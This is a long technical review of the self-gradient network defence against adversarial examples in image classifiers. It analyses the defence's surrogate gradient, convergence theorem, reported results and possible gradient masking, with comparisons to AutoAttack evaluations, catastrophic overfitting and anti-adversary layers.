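If these figures hold up, they are strong evidence against Katzir and Elovici's argument, since this network learned from exact gradients and still resisted most attacks. But they are slightly above the best CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's survey, which was measured with a different version of AutoAttack. The robustness also drops sharply when the oscillators have four dimensions instead of two. Because the result is so sensitive, independent researchers need to test it with attacks designed for this network.

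## How does a self-gradient network work, and what did its authors report?

A self-gradient network runs each picture through the same layers twice. It computes a gradient from the first run, uses it to alter the picture, and takes its answer from the second run. Aboutalebi and colleagues offered this as the practical version of their experiment with the loss gradient, which can't be computed at test time because it requires the true label.

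### The two passes

They built the network from a Wide ResNet-28-10. For a picture x and c possible classes, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on x with the gradient input set to zero, so that the picture goes in essentially as it is.
2. Add up the logits of all the classes: S(x) = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_c.
3. Backpropagate from S to the picture. This gives the input gradient ∂S/∂x, with one number for each colour value.
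4. Send this gradient through the self-gradient block, which has five layers. Each layer is a 1×1 convolution followed by the function tanh.
5. Add the block's output to the picture and run the network again. The highest logit in this second run decides the class.

With h for the block and f for the rest of the network, the output is f(x + h(∂S/∂x)).

A 1×1 convolution handles one pixel at a time, so the block can't compare a pixel with its neighbours. Each convolution replaces the pixel's three gradient values with weighted sums of them, using the same weights at every pixel. If all five layers keep three values per pixel, the whole block has only 5 × (9 + 3) = 60 adjustable numbers, compared with tens of millions in the rest of the network.

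The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Aboutalebi and colleagues chose these parts to imitate the attacker's ε · sign(gradient), and two layers would be enough for that. Suppose one gradient entry is 0.001. A weight of 3,000 in the first layer gives tanh(3), about 0.995, which is close to the entry's sign, 1. A weight of 0.031 in the next layer shrinks this to about 0.031, or 8/255, and a weight of −0.031 would give a step in the opposite direction. The block could therefore take or undo a step like that of the fast gradient sign method, but it would use the gradient of S instead of the gradient of the loss. Training sets the weights, however, and may produce something quite different. Aboutalebi and colleagues report that stacking five layers improved the results considerably, and they expected the block to act as a denoiser for attacked pictures.

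They trained the network for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on pictures attacked with a single gradient step at the usual budget of 8/255.

### What the sum of the logits leaves out

The sum S stands in for the loss because it needs no label. Aboutalebi and colleagues acknowledged that it differs from the function an attacker uses, but wrote that it "captures most of the gradient flow" of the network. The algebra gives no support for this. The two gradients are

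loss: Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∂zᵢ/∂x

stand-in: Σᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x

In the loss gradient, the weights on the logit gradients add up to zero, because the probabilities and the label entries each add up to one. In the earlier three-class example, the weights were −0.33, +0.24 and +0.09, while in the stand-in all three are 1.

Each logit zᵢ can be written as m + dᵢ, where m is the average of all the logits and the remainders dᵢ add up to zero. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the loss depends only on the remainders. The stand-in S is the sum of the logits, which equals c · m, so it depends only on m, which has no effect on the loss.

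Here are three versions of a two-class network with a score s = w·x. For any given picture, all three compute the same probability p of class 1.

| Logits | Loss gradient if class 1 is correct | Gradient of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| s and −s | −2(1 − p)w | 0 |
| 2s and 0 | −2(1 − p)w | 2w |
| 0 and −2s | −2(1 − p)w | −2w |

An attacker who uses the loss would find no difference between the three versions, but the self-gradient block would receive no signal from the first and opposite signals from the second and third.

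The same holds for deep networks. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that one can change the logit gradients arbitrarily, without changing the loss or its gradient, by adding the same function of the picture to every logit. Any function will do. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to tamper with heatmaps meant to show which parts of a picture a classifier relies on. It makes all the logits depend strongly on one corner of the network's last pooling layer, which radically changes the heatmaps computed from logits but leaves the probabilities the same.

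Ordinary training doesn't give the average logit a meaning either, even though nobody tampers with the network in this way. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) states that there is "no training pressure" for shifts common to all logits to follow the features of the image.

This can be shown exactly for the last layer. Let a be the layer's input and vᵢ the weights for class i, so that zᵢ = vᵢ·a plus an offset. The loss gradient for vᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)a, and these gradients add up to zero over all the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum v₁ + … + v_c from its random starting value. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at every step, only makes the sum smaller. The backward pass from S begins with this sum, so its initial signal is left over from the random starting weights, although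 the trained layers below shape it on its way to the picture.

A self-gradient network may avoid this. If training backpropagates the loss through the first run as well as the second, the last layer gets an additional gradient that is the same for every vᵢ and so changes this sum. The network could then learn to put useful information into the average logit. But the block would be using a signal that training created for it, which need not resemble the gradient that attackers use.

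The stand-in can also be viewed more favourably. Srinivas and Fleuret treat exp(zᵢ) as a measure of how probable the picture is together with class i, so the gradient of zᵢ points towards pictures more typical of that class. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 so that its logit gradients fitted the real distribution of pictures better. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%, but the gradients became more informative about what the network had responded to. They conjecture that ordinary training has some of this effect by accident. If so, the gradient of S might point from an attacked picture towards more natural ones, as a denoiser needs it to. But on this reading, the probability of the picture regardless of class is proportional to Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), and the gradient of its logarithm weights each logit gradient by pᵢ. The stand-in weights all ten classes equally, so when the picture shows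 a cat, nine tenths of the weight goes to other classes.

Aboutalebi and colleagues say they used the sum because it helped the block learn in their experiments. In the main text, they don't report how closely the sum's gradient agrees with the loss gradient, or what happens if the block receives random numbers of the same size. Without such a comparison, a gain from the block isn't evidence that the network benefits from the attacker's information.

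### The convergence theorem

The design has a circularity that Aboutalebi and colleagues noticed themselves. An attacker faces the complete network f(x + h(∂S/∂x)), whose gradient is not the one that the first run computed. Feeding in the new gradient would change the network's gradient again, and so on. They argued that this settles down. For a function f, they define

f⁰(x) = f(x) and fⁿ(x) = f(x + ε∇fⁿ⁻¹(x))

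Here ε is a fixed number that scales the gradient. Their theorem is that if 0 ≤ ε < 1, the difference fⁿ(x) − fⁿ⁻¹(x) goes to zero as n grows.

This is false as stated. Take f(x) = (3/2)x² with ε = 0.5. The gradient is 3x, so

f¹(x) = f(x + 0.5 · 3x) = f(2.5x) = 9.375x²

Every later iterate is also a multiple of x², and a coefficient a becomes 1.5(1 + a)² at the next step. At x = 1 the values are 1.5, 9.375, about 161 and about 39,590. The values and the differences between them grow without limit.

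The proof expands each iterate around x and ends with a factor εⁿ⁻¹, which goes to zero. But that factor multiplies derivatives of higher and higher order, and the theorem has no condition that prevents them from growing faster than εⁿ⁻¹ shrinks.

The theorem lacks a condition on smoothness, namely a limit on how fast the gradient changes from one input to another. Mathematicians usually state it as a Lipschitz condition with a constant L:

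|∇f(u) − ∇f(v)| ≤ L · |u − v| for all inputs u and v

A simpler process computes the gradient, adds ε times it to the original picture, computes the gradient there, and repeats. Each change in the gradient is at most εL times the previous one, so the process converges if εL is below 1. In the example, L is 3 and εL is 1.5, so the gradients are 3, 7.5, 14.25 and so on, with each gap 1.5 times the last. The theorem's definition has a stricter condition for convergence, because it differentiates the whole iterate each time. For functions of the form (L/2)x², it converges only if εL is at most 1/4.

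Limiting ε alone cannot be enough, because multiplying all the logits by 100 makes a network's gradients, and L, 100 times as large without changing any of its decisions.

ReLU networks don't meet the Lipschitz condition, because their gradients jump at the borders between linear regions. But the gradient of S is constant inside a region, so if the correction is small enough to stay within it, the second gradient equals the first and the process finishes after one step.

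Aboutalebi and colleagues also measured convergence. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, started with a gradient of zero and fed each new gradient back in. The difference between successive gradients dropped sharply after the first step and ended close to zero, which is why they used a single loop. For that network, the measurement is better evidence of convergence than the theorem, but it doesn't show that the gradient is useful for classification.

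### The reported results

They compared the network with two kinds of adversarial training. The first is the standard PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues. The second, from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018), attacks each training picture with a single step from a random starting point, aimed at the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability. It also moves part of the label's probability from the correct class to the others.

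The figures below are accuracies in per cent. The altered pictures stay within 8/255 of the originals, and "CW" here means PGD with a Carlini-Wagner-style loss.

| Data set and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-based | 85.7 | 54.9 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral | 91.2 | 70.7 | – | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10, self-gradient | 90.9 | 81.4 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
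| CIFAR-100, PGD-based | 59.9 | 28.5 | 23.1 | 22.3 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100, bilateral | 68.2 | 60.8 | – | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-100, self-gradient | 72.9 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| SVHN, PGD-based | 93.9 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| SVHN, bilateral | 94.1 | 69.8 | – | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| SVHN, self-gradient | 95.9 | 79.0 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

Against ten-step PGD, the self-gradient network beats PGD-based training by 18 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on all three data sets, and it is also more accurate on unaltered pictures. Bilateral training does better only on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, by 0.3 points, and against FGSM on CIFAR-100. The self-gradient network's accuracy falls by less than one point when PGD goes from 10 to 100 steps. These results do not establish whether the attacks were strong enough.

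In their abstract, Aboutalebi and colleagues claim a 10% improvement on CIFAR-10 over state-of-the-art methods. Their network's lead over bilateral training is 8.7 points under 100 steps of PGD and 10.3 under CW. Their CIFAR-10 results for ordinary, PGD-based and bilateral training are identical to those in a table from *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, published a year earlier by Zhang and Wang (2019), who had also introduced bilateral training. But they left out that table's row for Zhang and Wang's new method, which alters training pictures without using the labels. That method reached 70.9% under ten steps of PGD, 6.5 points more than the self-gradient network, and 60.6% under CW, 3.5 points less.

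If they took the other rows from that table, the comparison is also less controlled than it looks, because different laboratories trained the networks. The same pair of numbers, 85.7% and 45.1%, appears as the picture-only result in their experiment with the loss gradient.

All of the older figures look less impressive now. Croce and Hein used stronger attacks to reduce the accuracy of two bilaterally trained CIFAR-10 models to roughly 29% to 34%. Even if the 64% figure is accurate, it is no longer high, since the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey does better under AutoAttack.

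### Is the training ten times faster?

Aboutalebi and colleagues claim that their network converges to a robust solution at least ten times faster than one trained with PGD. They base this on the number of attack steps. PGD-based training usually needs ten or more per picture, which multiplies the running time, whereas the self-gradient network needs one. The main text gives no training times.

The count leaves out much of the computation. If one forward and one backward pass through the Wide ResNet is one unit of work, adversarial training of an ordinary network takes 11 units per picture with a ten-step attack and 2 with a one-step attack, which lowers the ratio to 5.5. A self-gradient network needs two forward and backward passes for every one in an ordinary network, so its training takes at least 4 units, and the advantage falls to less than a factor of three. Zhang and Wang's PGD-based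 network used seven steps and 100 epochs, or 800 units per picture in total. At 200 epochs, the self-gradient network also needs at least 800.

One-step training doesn't depend on the block, either. Earlier in the same year, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained ordinary networks on one-step attacks and tested them on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. Robust accuracy was 0.00% when the training attack started from the unaltered picture, but 46.06% when it started from a random point and took a slightly longer step. That second version trained in 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same engineering shortcuts took 69 minutes and gave 50.69%.

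One-step training can fail abruptly, though. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a smaller ResNet during one-step training without a random start. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. With a random start, the training works for perturbations of up to 8/255 but fails completely at 10/255. The self-gradient network's 81.4% accuracy under FGSM is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because a network with 0% accuracy under PGD can score higher. Its 64% accuracy under PGD suggests that it avoided this collapse.

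### With the block switched off

The most revealing experiment in the paper takes the trained networks and disables the self-gradient block at test time. What remains is an ordinary Wide ResNet that classifies a picture in a single forward pass. These are the accuracies under ten steps of PGD:

| Data set | PGD-based training | Self-gradient, block off | Self-gradient, block on | Share of the gain left with the block off |
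|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.1% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.1% | 36.7% | 43.0% | 68% |
| SVHN | 49.5% | 66.1% | 67.5% | 92% |

The last column gives the share of the lead over PGD-based training that remains without the block. On CIFAR-10, for example, 15.5 of the 19.3 points remain. The block hardly affects accuracy on unaltered pictures, and CIFAR-10 accuracy is slightly higher without it (91.15% compared with 90.9%).

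So most of the gain doesn't come from reading the gradient at test time. This poses a problem for the missing-information claim, because Aboutalebi and colleagues blamed vulnerability on a network not receiving its own gradient. With the block off, this network doesn't receive its gradient either, but it keeps most of its measured robustness. Reading the gradient adds at most 1.4 to 6.4 points in this test. It may add less, since the network learned to classify corrected pictures, and part of the drop could come from testing it on uncorrected ones.

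Aboutalebi and colleagues suggested switching the block off after training, which saves computation but slightly lowers accuracy under attack. The block may still have helped during training. It changes the pictures the second run learns from, which could work like an extra perturbation. If the training also differentiates through the first run, it may push the weights towards better-behaved gradients. If the block did help during training, a weaker form of the hypothesis would still hold: a network learns more from attacked pictures when its own gradient is available during training.

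The gain could also come from the rest of the training recipe. The main text has no control that trains the same Wide ResNet on the same one-step attacks for 200 epochs without the gradient block. The closest substitute is a Wide ResNet-28-10 that Zhang and Wang trained without the block on one-step attacks for 200 epochs, using softened labels that gave the correct class only about half of the probability. It scored 56.0% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 44.9% for PGD-based training and 64.0% for the self-gradient network. By that measure, the recipe would account for 11 points of the self-gradient network's 19-point gain over PGD-based training.

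The softened labels matter a lot here. Wang and Zhang earlier tried one-step training with a random start and ordinary labels, though probably for only half as many epochs, and got 42.9% under the same attack, slightly less than PGD-based training. With softened labels the figure rose to 49.0%. Aboutalebi and colleagues don't mention softened labels in the main text. If they used ordinary ones, the recipe would explain much less of the gain, and more of it would come from the block's effect on training or from weaknesses in the attacks.

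## Would the self-gradient network survive a stronger attack?

Aboutalebi and colleagues measured the 64% robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network using PGD with two losses. Both attacks follow the gradient of the complete network, including the self-gradient block. The attacks estimate robustness well only if that gradient leads to harmful changes to the image wherever such changes exist. If it doesn't, the defence masks its gradients and the measured accuracy is too high.

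### How masked gradients inflate a score

A PGD attack counts as failed if the network still classifies the final picture correctly, whether no harmful change exists or PGD didn't find one. Suppose harmful changes exist for 90% of a network's pictures, but the gradient leads PGD to them for only 40% of the pictures. The tester then reports 60% robust accuracy, when the true figure is 10%.

When Athalye and colleagues found masking in seven of nine defences, they sorted the problem into three kinds and developed a remedy for each.

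| Kind of gradient | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step has no derivative, or the computer gets the derivative wrong | Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA): run the real step forwards and a similar smooth step backwards |
| Stochastic | The defence makes random choices at test time | Expectation over transformation (EOT): average the gradient over many random draws |
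| Vanishing or exploding | The computation is very long, for example because one network evaluation feeds the next | Reparameterisation: search only among inputs that the long computation leaves unchanged |

With these remedies they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, also shows that masking can weaken adversarial training. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones and four zeros, a step with no useful derivative. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a gradient attack adapted to the encoding. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for PGD-based adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explained that the network had trained against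 a weak attack and so had not learned to resist a strong one. The designers' own tests suggested that their white-box attack wasn't working properly, because attacked pictures made on a different network lowered accuracy further, to 67%, even though that attacker should have been weaker.

### What the attacker's gradient leaves out

The self-gradient network makes no random choices, and Aboutalebi and colleagues argued that it stays differentiable because its two runs don't form a loop. An attacker can therefore backpropagate through the whole computation. The resulting derivative is correct but leaves out information the attacker would want.

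The second run receives the corrected picture u = x + h(∂S/∂x), where S is the sum of the logits in the first run and h is the self-gradient block. If the attacker changes x slightly, u changes for two reasons. The picture itself has moved, and the correction may be different because S can have a different gradient at the new picture. The chain rule combines the two:

∂L/∂x = (I + H · Jᵀ) · ∂L/∂u

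Here ∂L/∂u is the loss gradient at the corrected picture, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. J is the derivative of the block's output with respect to its input. H holds the second derivatives of S, which measure how fast the gradient of S changes as the picture changes. The term with H accounts for all of the correction's response to a change in the picture.

In a standard Wide ResNet, H is zero for almost every picture. The network's only non-linear function is ReLU, and the other operations (convolutions, sums, averages and normalisation with fixed constants) are linear at test time, so the gradient of S is constant within each linear region. It jumps at the borders, but an attacker practically never lands exactly on one. The formula shrinks to

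∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂u

This is the gradient an attacker would get by treating the correction as a constant. PGD recomputes the correction at every step, but its gradient doesn't account for how the correction changes with the input.

The usual form of BPDA doesn't supply the missing term. Many defences clean the picture and return something close to the original. For these, Athalye and colleagues replaced the derivative of the cleaning step with the identity matrix I. In the self-gradient network, the exact derivative of that step is already I, so using BPDA this way would repeat the same attack.

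A one-dimensional example shows how the omission can mislead an attacker. Let S(x) = ReLU(x), whose slope is 0 below x = 0 and 1 above. The block multiplies this slope by −0.5 to get u, and the correct class leads its rival by u + 0.3. The picture starts at x = −0.05, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.1.

- At the start the correction is 0 and the lead is 0.25. The gradient of the lead is +1, so an attacker who wants to lower it moves left.
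- At the left limit, x = −0.15, the lead is still 0.15 and the network is right.
- At the right limit, x = 0.05, the slope of S is 1, so the correction is −0.5 and u is −0.45. The lead is −0.15 and the network is wrong.

The gradient points the attacker away from the harmful change. The attacker can correct this by replacing ReLU(x) in the first run with a smoother function, log(1 + exp(20x))/20, when computing gradients. This function's second derivative at the starting point is about 3.9. The factor in front of the gradient becomes 1 minus half of that second derivative, or about −0.97, so the attacker moves right, toward the harmful change. This is also a kind of BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues note can give a more useful gradient even for networks that are already differentiable.

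In a real network the jumps could matter a lot. The block ends in tanh, so it can in principle change a colour value by up to 1, about 32 times the attacker's budget of 8/255. The size of the trained corrections isn't in the paper's main text.

Training can also exploit the omission. A small change to a weight changes the slope of S, but a small change to the picture within a linear region does not. So if training backpropagates through the first run, it can shape the correction, even though attackers get no derivative of the correction with respect to the picture. The one-step attacks used in training lack the same term, so the network may have trained against weaker attacks than an attacker who included the term could mount, as happened with thermometer encoding.

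The algebra is a reason to test the network with attacks that don't depend on the missing term, but it doesn't prove that the network masks its gradients. A jump in the correction can also cancel the attacker's change, and if it did so for every change within the budget, the network would be truly robust.

### A smooth defence that fooled AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that a defence made of ordinary differentiable layers can still mask gradients. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. A skip connection carries the picture past the denoiser's layers, so those layers only supply a correction, much as the self-gradient block does. The researchers kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained the denoiser on PGD attacks for at most one epoch, at such a low learning rate that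 the denoiser hardly altered the pictures.

These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies for an ordinary ResNet-18 behind such a denoiser, on a sample of 500 pictures and with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 88% |
| The gradient attacks in AutoAttack | 75% |
| Square Attack | 1% |
| PGD with the denoiser left out of the gradient | 0% |

Without the denoiser, the same PGD attack had reduced accuracy to 0%. The network appeared robust to gradient attacks but had no robustness. Boytsov and colleagues checked whether numerical errors could explain why the gradient attacks failed, and concluded that the denoiser masked the gradients.

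Square Attack exposed this network's weakness because it needs no gradient. Boytsov and colleagues then showed that a defence can get past Square Attack too. They built three such models and used one at random for each query, which presumably makes it hard for Square Attack to tell whether a change has helped. When the classifiers had also gone through adversarial training at a small budget of 2/255, this ensemble scored 90.8% under an extended AutoAttack. The score fell to 18.2% under an adaptive attack, which computed changes using the classifiers alone and then applied them to the complete defence.

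The public RobustBench ranking doesn't accept randomised models, so this ensemble couldn't have topped it. The self-gradient network isn't randomised, and it trains all its layers together for 200 epochs, so the figures don't apply to it. But they show that a network can be differentiable and have a skip connection and still mask its gradients, and that AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of an unusual design.

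### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients. The main text of the self-gradient paper reports results relevant to only one of them.

| Sign of masking | Self-gradient network on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do more damage than many-step attacks | Absent: 81.4% accuracy under FGSM, 64.4% under ten-step PGD |
| Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks | No black-box results |
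| Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some pictures | No results |
| Random sampling finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss | No results |
| Bigger budgets don't do more damage | Results at 8/255 only |

Aboutalebi and colleagues wrote that their network should also resist black-box attacks, because these are generally weaker than white-box attacks. That reasoning fails when gradients are masked, which is why the list includes a comparison of the two.

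The drop of only half a point between 10 and 100 steps of PGD is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the attack had more or less converged. But Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss typically levels off after a few steps, often below the loss a better attack reaches, and they warned against judging an attack's strength by its number of steps.

Even if the network showed none of the five signs, it could still fail against a stronger attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and that had passed the whole checklist. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255. Under ten steps of PGD, it scored 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 random draws,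 the noisy network's score fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% without noise, so the defence had made the network slightly weaker while making attacks harder to find.

Athalye and colleagues had said that their list of signs might not cover every case of masking. Popovic and colleagues found several papers that still treated the list as sufficient. They recommended adding averaged-gradient attacks to it, but acknowledged that this might still miss some masking. Averaging wouldn't help against the self-gradient network, because it has no randomness to average over.

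### One-step training can fail suddenly

The self-gradient network scored 64.4% under ten-step PGD with the block on and 60.6% with it off. With the block off, it is an ordinary Wide ResNet, which has no correction that could respond to the attack. If PGD attacked the network in the form being tested, the missing term can therefore directly inflate only the 3.8-point difference. Any large error in the 60.6% must have another cause, most likely the one-step training.

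Wong and colleagues gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the kind of collapse under PGD that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked. FGSM causes it when used as the training attack, and so did a one-step version of DeepFool in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). Wong and colleagues found that when training attacks started from the unaltered picture, stopping training before the collapse left the network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD. Steps of 16/255, which always push the change to the edge of the budget, caused a collapse even when the attacks started from a random point.

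Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse almost batch by batch in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, and a rerun with more frequent checkpoints showed that the fall took only 75 batches. Meanwhile, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose. The training attack's direction was close to that of a PGD attack before the collapse and unrelated to it afterward. The training attack then had no effect, so the network was effectively training on unaltered pictures.

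The training loss did not signal the collapse. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed network. Along this line, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% of its initial value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back toward the robust ones.

The self-gradient network's accuracy under PGD rules out a full collapse. Pan found that weak multi-step attacks can miss a collapse, with accuracy rising to 86% under three small steps even though ten steps defeated the network. But Aboutalebi and colleagues used up to 100 steps. Their tests don't rule out a partial failure, in which following the cross-entropy gradient still helps an attacker, but not very well.

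### Networks that failed under AutoAttack

Tests on close relatives of the self-gradient network give good evidence that such partial failures happen. Croce and Hein tested two networks trained with the bilateral method, which Aboutalebi and colleagues used as a baseline, and one trained with feature scattering, a later method by Zhang and Wang. All three are Wide ResNet-28-10s, the same architecture as the self-gradient network. The bilateral networks may not be the exact variant that Aboutalebi and colleagues tested. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 8/255. "Logit-ratio loss" means an attack that targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss made from ratios of logit differences.

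| Network | Originally reported | Cross-entropy loss | Logit-ratio loss | Square Attack | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral training, network A | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Bilateral training, network B | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| PGD-based training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
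| One-step training, random start | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 53.3% | 43.2% |

The first three networks kept about 60% to 70% accuracy after 100 steps of the cross-entropy attack. Changing the loss and the targets lowered their accuracy by another 25 to 40 points. Square Attack, a black-box test, would have missed the problem on its own. The last two networks lost only about three points in all. One of them used one-step training, so that method doesn't by itself inflate the score.

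The self-gradient network did about as well under the Carlini-Wagner-style loss as under ordinary PGD, which counts slightly in its favour. In the comparison by Aboutalebi and colleagues, the bilateral network also did nearly as well under that loss, scoring 56.2% after 20 steps compared with 57.5% under ordinary PGD.

The self-gradient network's 90.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures is another hint that it might not survive a stronger attack. Among the deterministic CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, six classified more than 90% of unaltered pictures correctly, but none of those six classified more than 36.5% correctly under AutoAttack. This evidence is only circumstantial, and it reflects the methods of 2020, since the best network in Bunzel's survey now does well on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

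### Where 64% would rank

The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, with the help of extra training data. The best network without extra data or pre-training kept 53.42%. If the self-gradient network's true accuracy under attack were 64%, it would have ranked first, with one-step training and, as far as the main text indicates, no extra images. That would have been an extraordinary result, but only the weaker attacks support it.

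More recent results from one-step training suggest how extraordinary that would be. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops, and reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs, the highest Pan knew of for a fast method. Pan used a smaller network, a ResNet-18, which accounts for some of the difference.

The best RobustBench scores have since passed 64%. Boytsov and colleagues reported that, when they wrote, the highest were 66.6% with the original training pictures and 71.1% with extra data. If the network's 64% were confirmed, it would still be about 11 points above the mean of the 98 models in Bunzel's survey and about 11 below the best.

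If the self-gradient network lost three points under AutoAttack, as the PGD-trained network did, its accuracy would be about 61%. If it lost as much as the bilateral and feature-scattering networks did, its accuracy would be between 24% and 40%. The architecture, the one-step training and the high accuracy on unaltered pictures make the second outcome look more likely, but only a measurement could confirm it.

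Apparently nobody has published a test of the self-gradient network against a stronger attack. A search of preprints for re-evaluations found only the original paper, and no independent replication has turned up. Aboutalebi and colleagues say their supplementary material links to the code. With the code and the trained weights, other researchers could run most of the necessary tests without training anything.

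### Tests that would settle it

AutoAttack is the natural first test because it is far more thorough than 100 steps of PGD, using up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 black-box queries per picture. The tester has to run both of the network's passes again at every step, and should report the results of the four attacks separately as well as together. A large gap between the results with the two PGD losses would suggest the same problem that made the bilateral networks fail. If Square Attack succeeded on pictures where the gradient attacks failed, that would suggest gradient masking.

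Several further tests should target the self-gradient design itself:

1. Attack the complete network with a smooth function in place of ReLU in the first run, on the backward pass only, and try several degrees of smoothness. This restores the missing term.
2. Compute attacks with the block switched off and submit them to the network with the block on, as Boytsov and colleagues did with their denoiser. Then do the reverse.
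3. Estimate gradients from the scores alone, with steps large enough to cross borders between linear regions. Such estimates include the correction's response.
4. Raise the budget in stages to the full range from black to white. Accuracy should fall steadily to zero.

The tester should count a picture as robust only if it survives every attack, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, rather than report an average for each attack. A defence can fail on different pictures under different attacks, so the combined figure is often lower than the figure for any single attack.

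Finding out what the block contributes would require training two new Wide ResNets, one with the block and one without, using the same one-step attacks, labels and number of epochs. Each would need to be trained with several random seeds because the results of one-step training depend heavily on chance. Without the resets, half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. If the network with the block remained more accurate under the strongest attack on each, the gradient would explain some of its robustness. Switching the block off at test time would then show whether the benefit comes from using the gradient at that stage or from training with it.

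## Can a network correct its input with its own gradient at test time?

The self-gradient network learns its correction during training. A simpler design uses a fixed rule to compute a correction from the gradient of an already trained classifier, without further training. This is a cleaner test of whether a network benefits from its own gradient, because one can compare the same weights with and without the correction.

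### The anti-adversary layer

An attacker lowers the network's confidence in the true class. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed doing the opposite just before the network answers. The network doesn't know the true class, so their layer uses the predicted one. For a classifier f and a picture x, it works as follows:

1. Run f on x and note the top class. Start with a correction γ of zero.
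2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at x + γ, with the top class from step 1 as the label.
3. Move γ by a fixed amount α against the sign of each gradient entry, which raises the confidence in that class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once, then classify x + γ.

This is a two-step fast gradient sign method with the direction reversed and the network's predicted label in place of the true one. For robust networks, Alfarra and colleagues set the step size α to 0.15, so two steps can change a colour value by 0.3, nearly ten times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

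The reported gains were very large. In this table, "robust network" means one trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a variant of adversarial training.

| Network and data set | Attack | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | NES, 10,000 queries | 4.8% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | NES, 10,000 queries | 21.0% | 66.0% |
| Robust network, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 66.2% | 80.7% |
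| Robust network, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Robust network, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 29.2% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same in all five cases. The 79.2% would beat the best CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's survey, and reaching it took no training.

Alfarra and colleagues also offered a theorem about SimBA, a black-box attack that picks one colour value at random, tries raising and lowering it by ε, and keeps whichever version has the highest loss. In the theorem, the layer answers each move with a step of (1 − c)ε the other way, so the attacker's net progress is only cε. If c is zero or negative, the attacker gets nowhere. If c is between 0 and 1, the attacker's query budget grows by the factor

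G(c) = (ρ/n − Lε/2) / (c · (ρ/n − Lεc/2))

Here n is the number of inputs, L limits how fast the loss gradient can change, and ρ is the gradient size at which the attacker stops. If the layer's step is half as long as the attacker's, the factor is between 1.33 and 2, depending on L.

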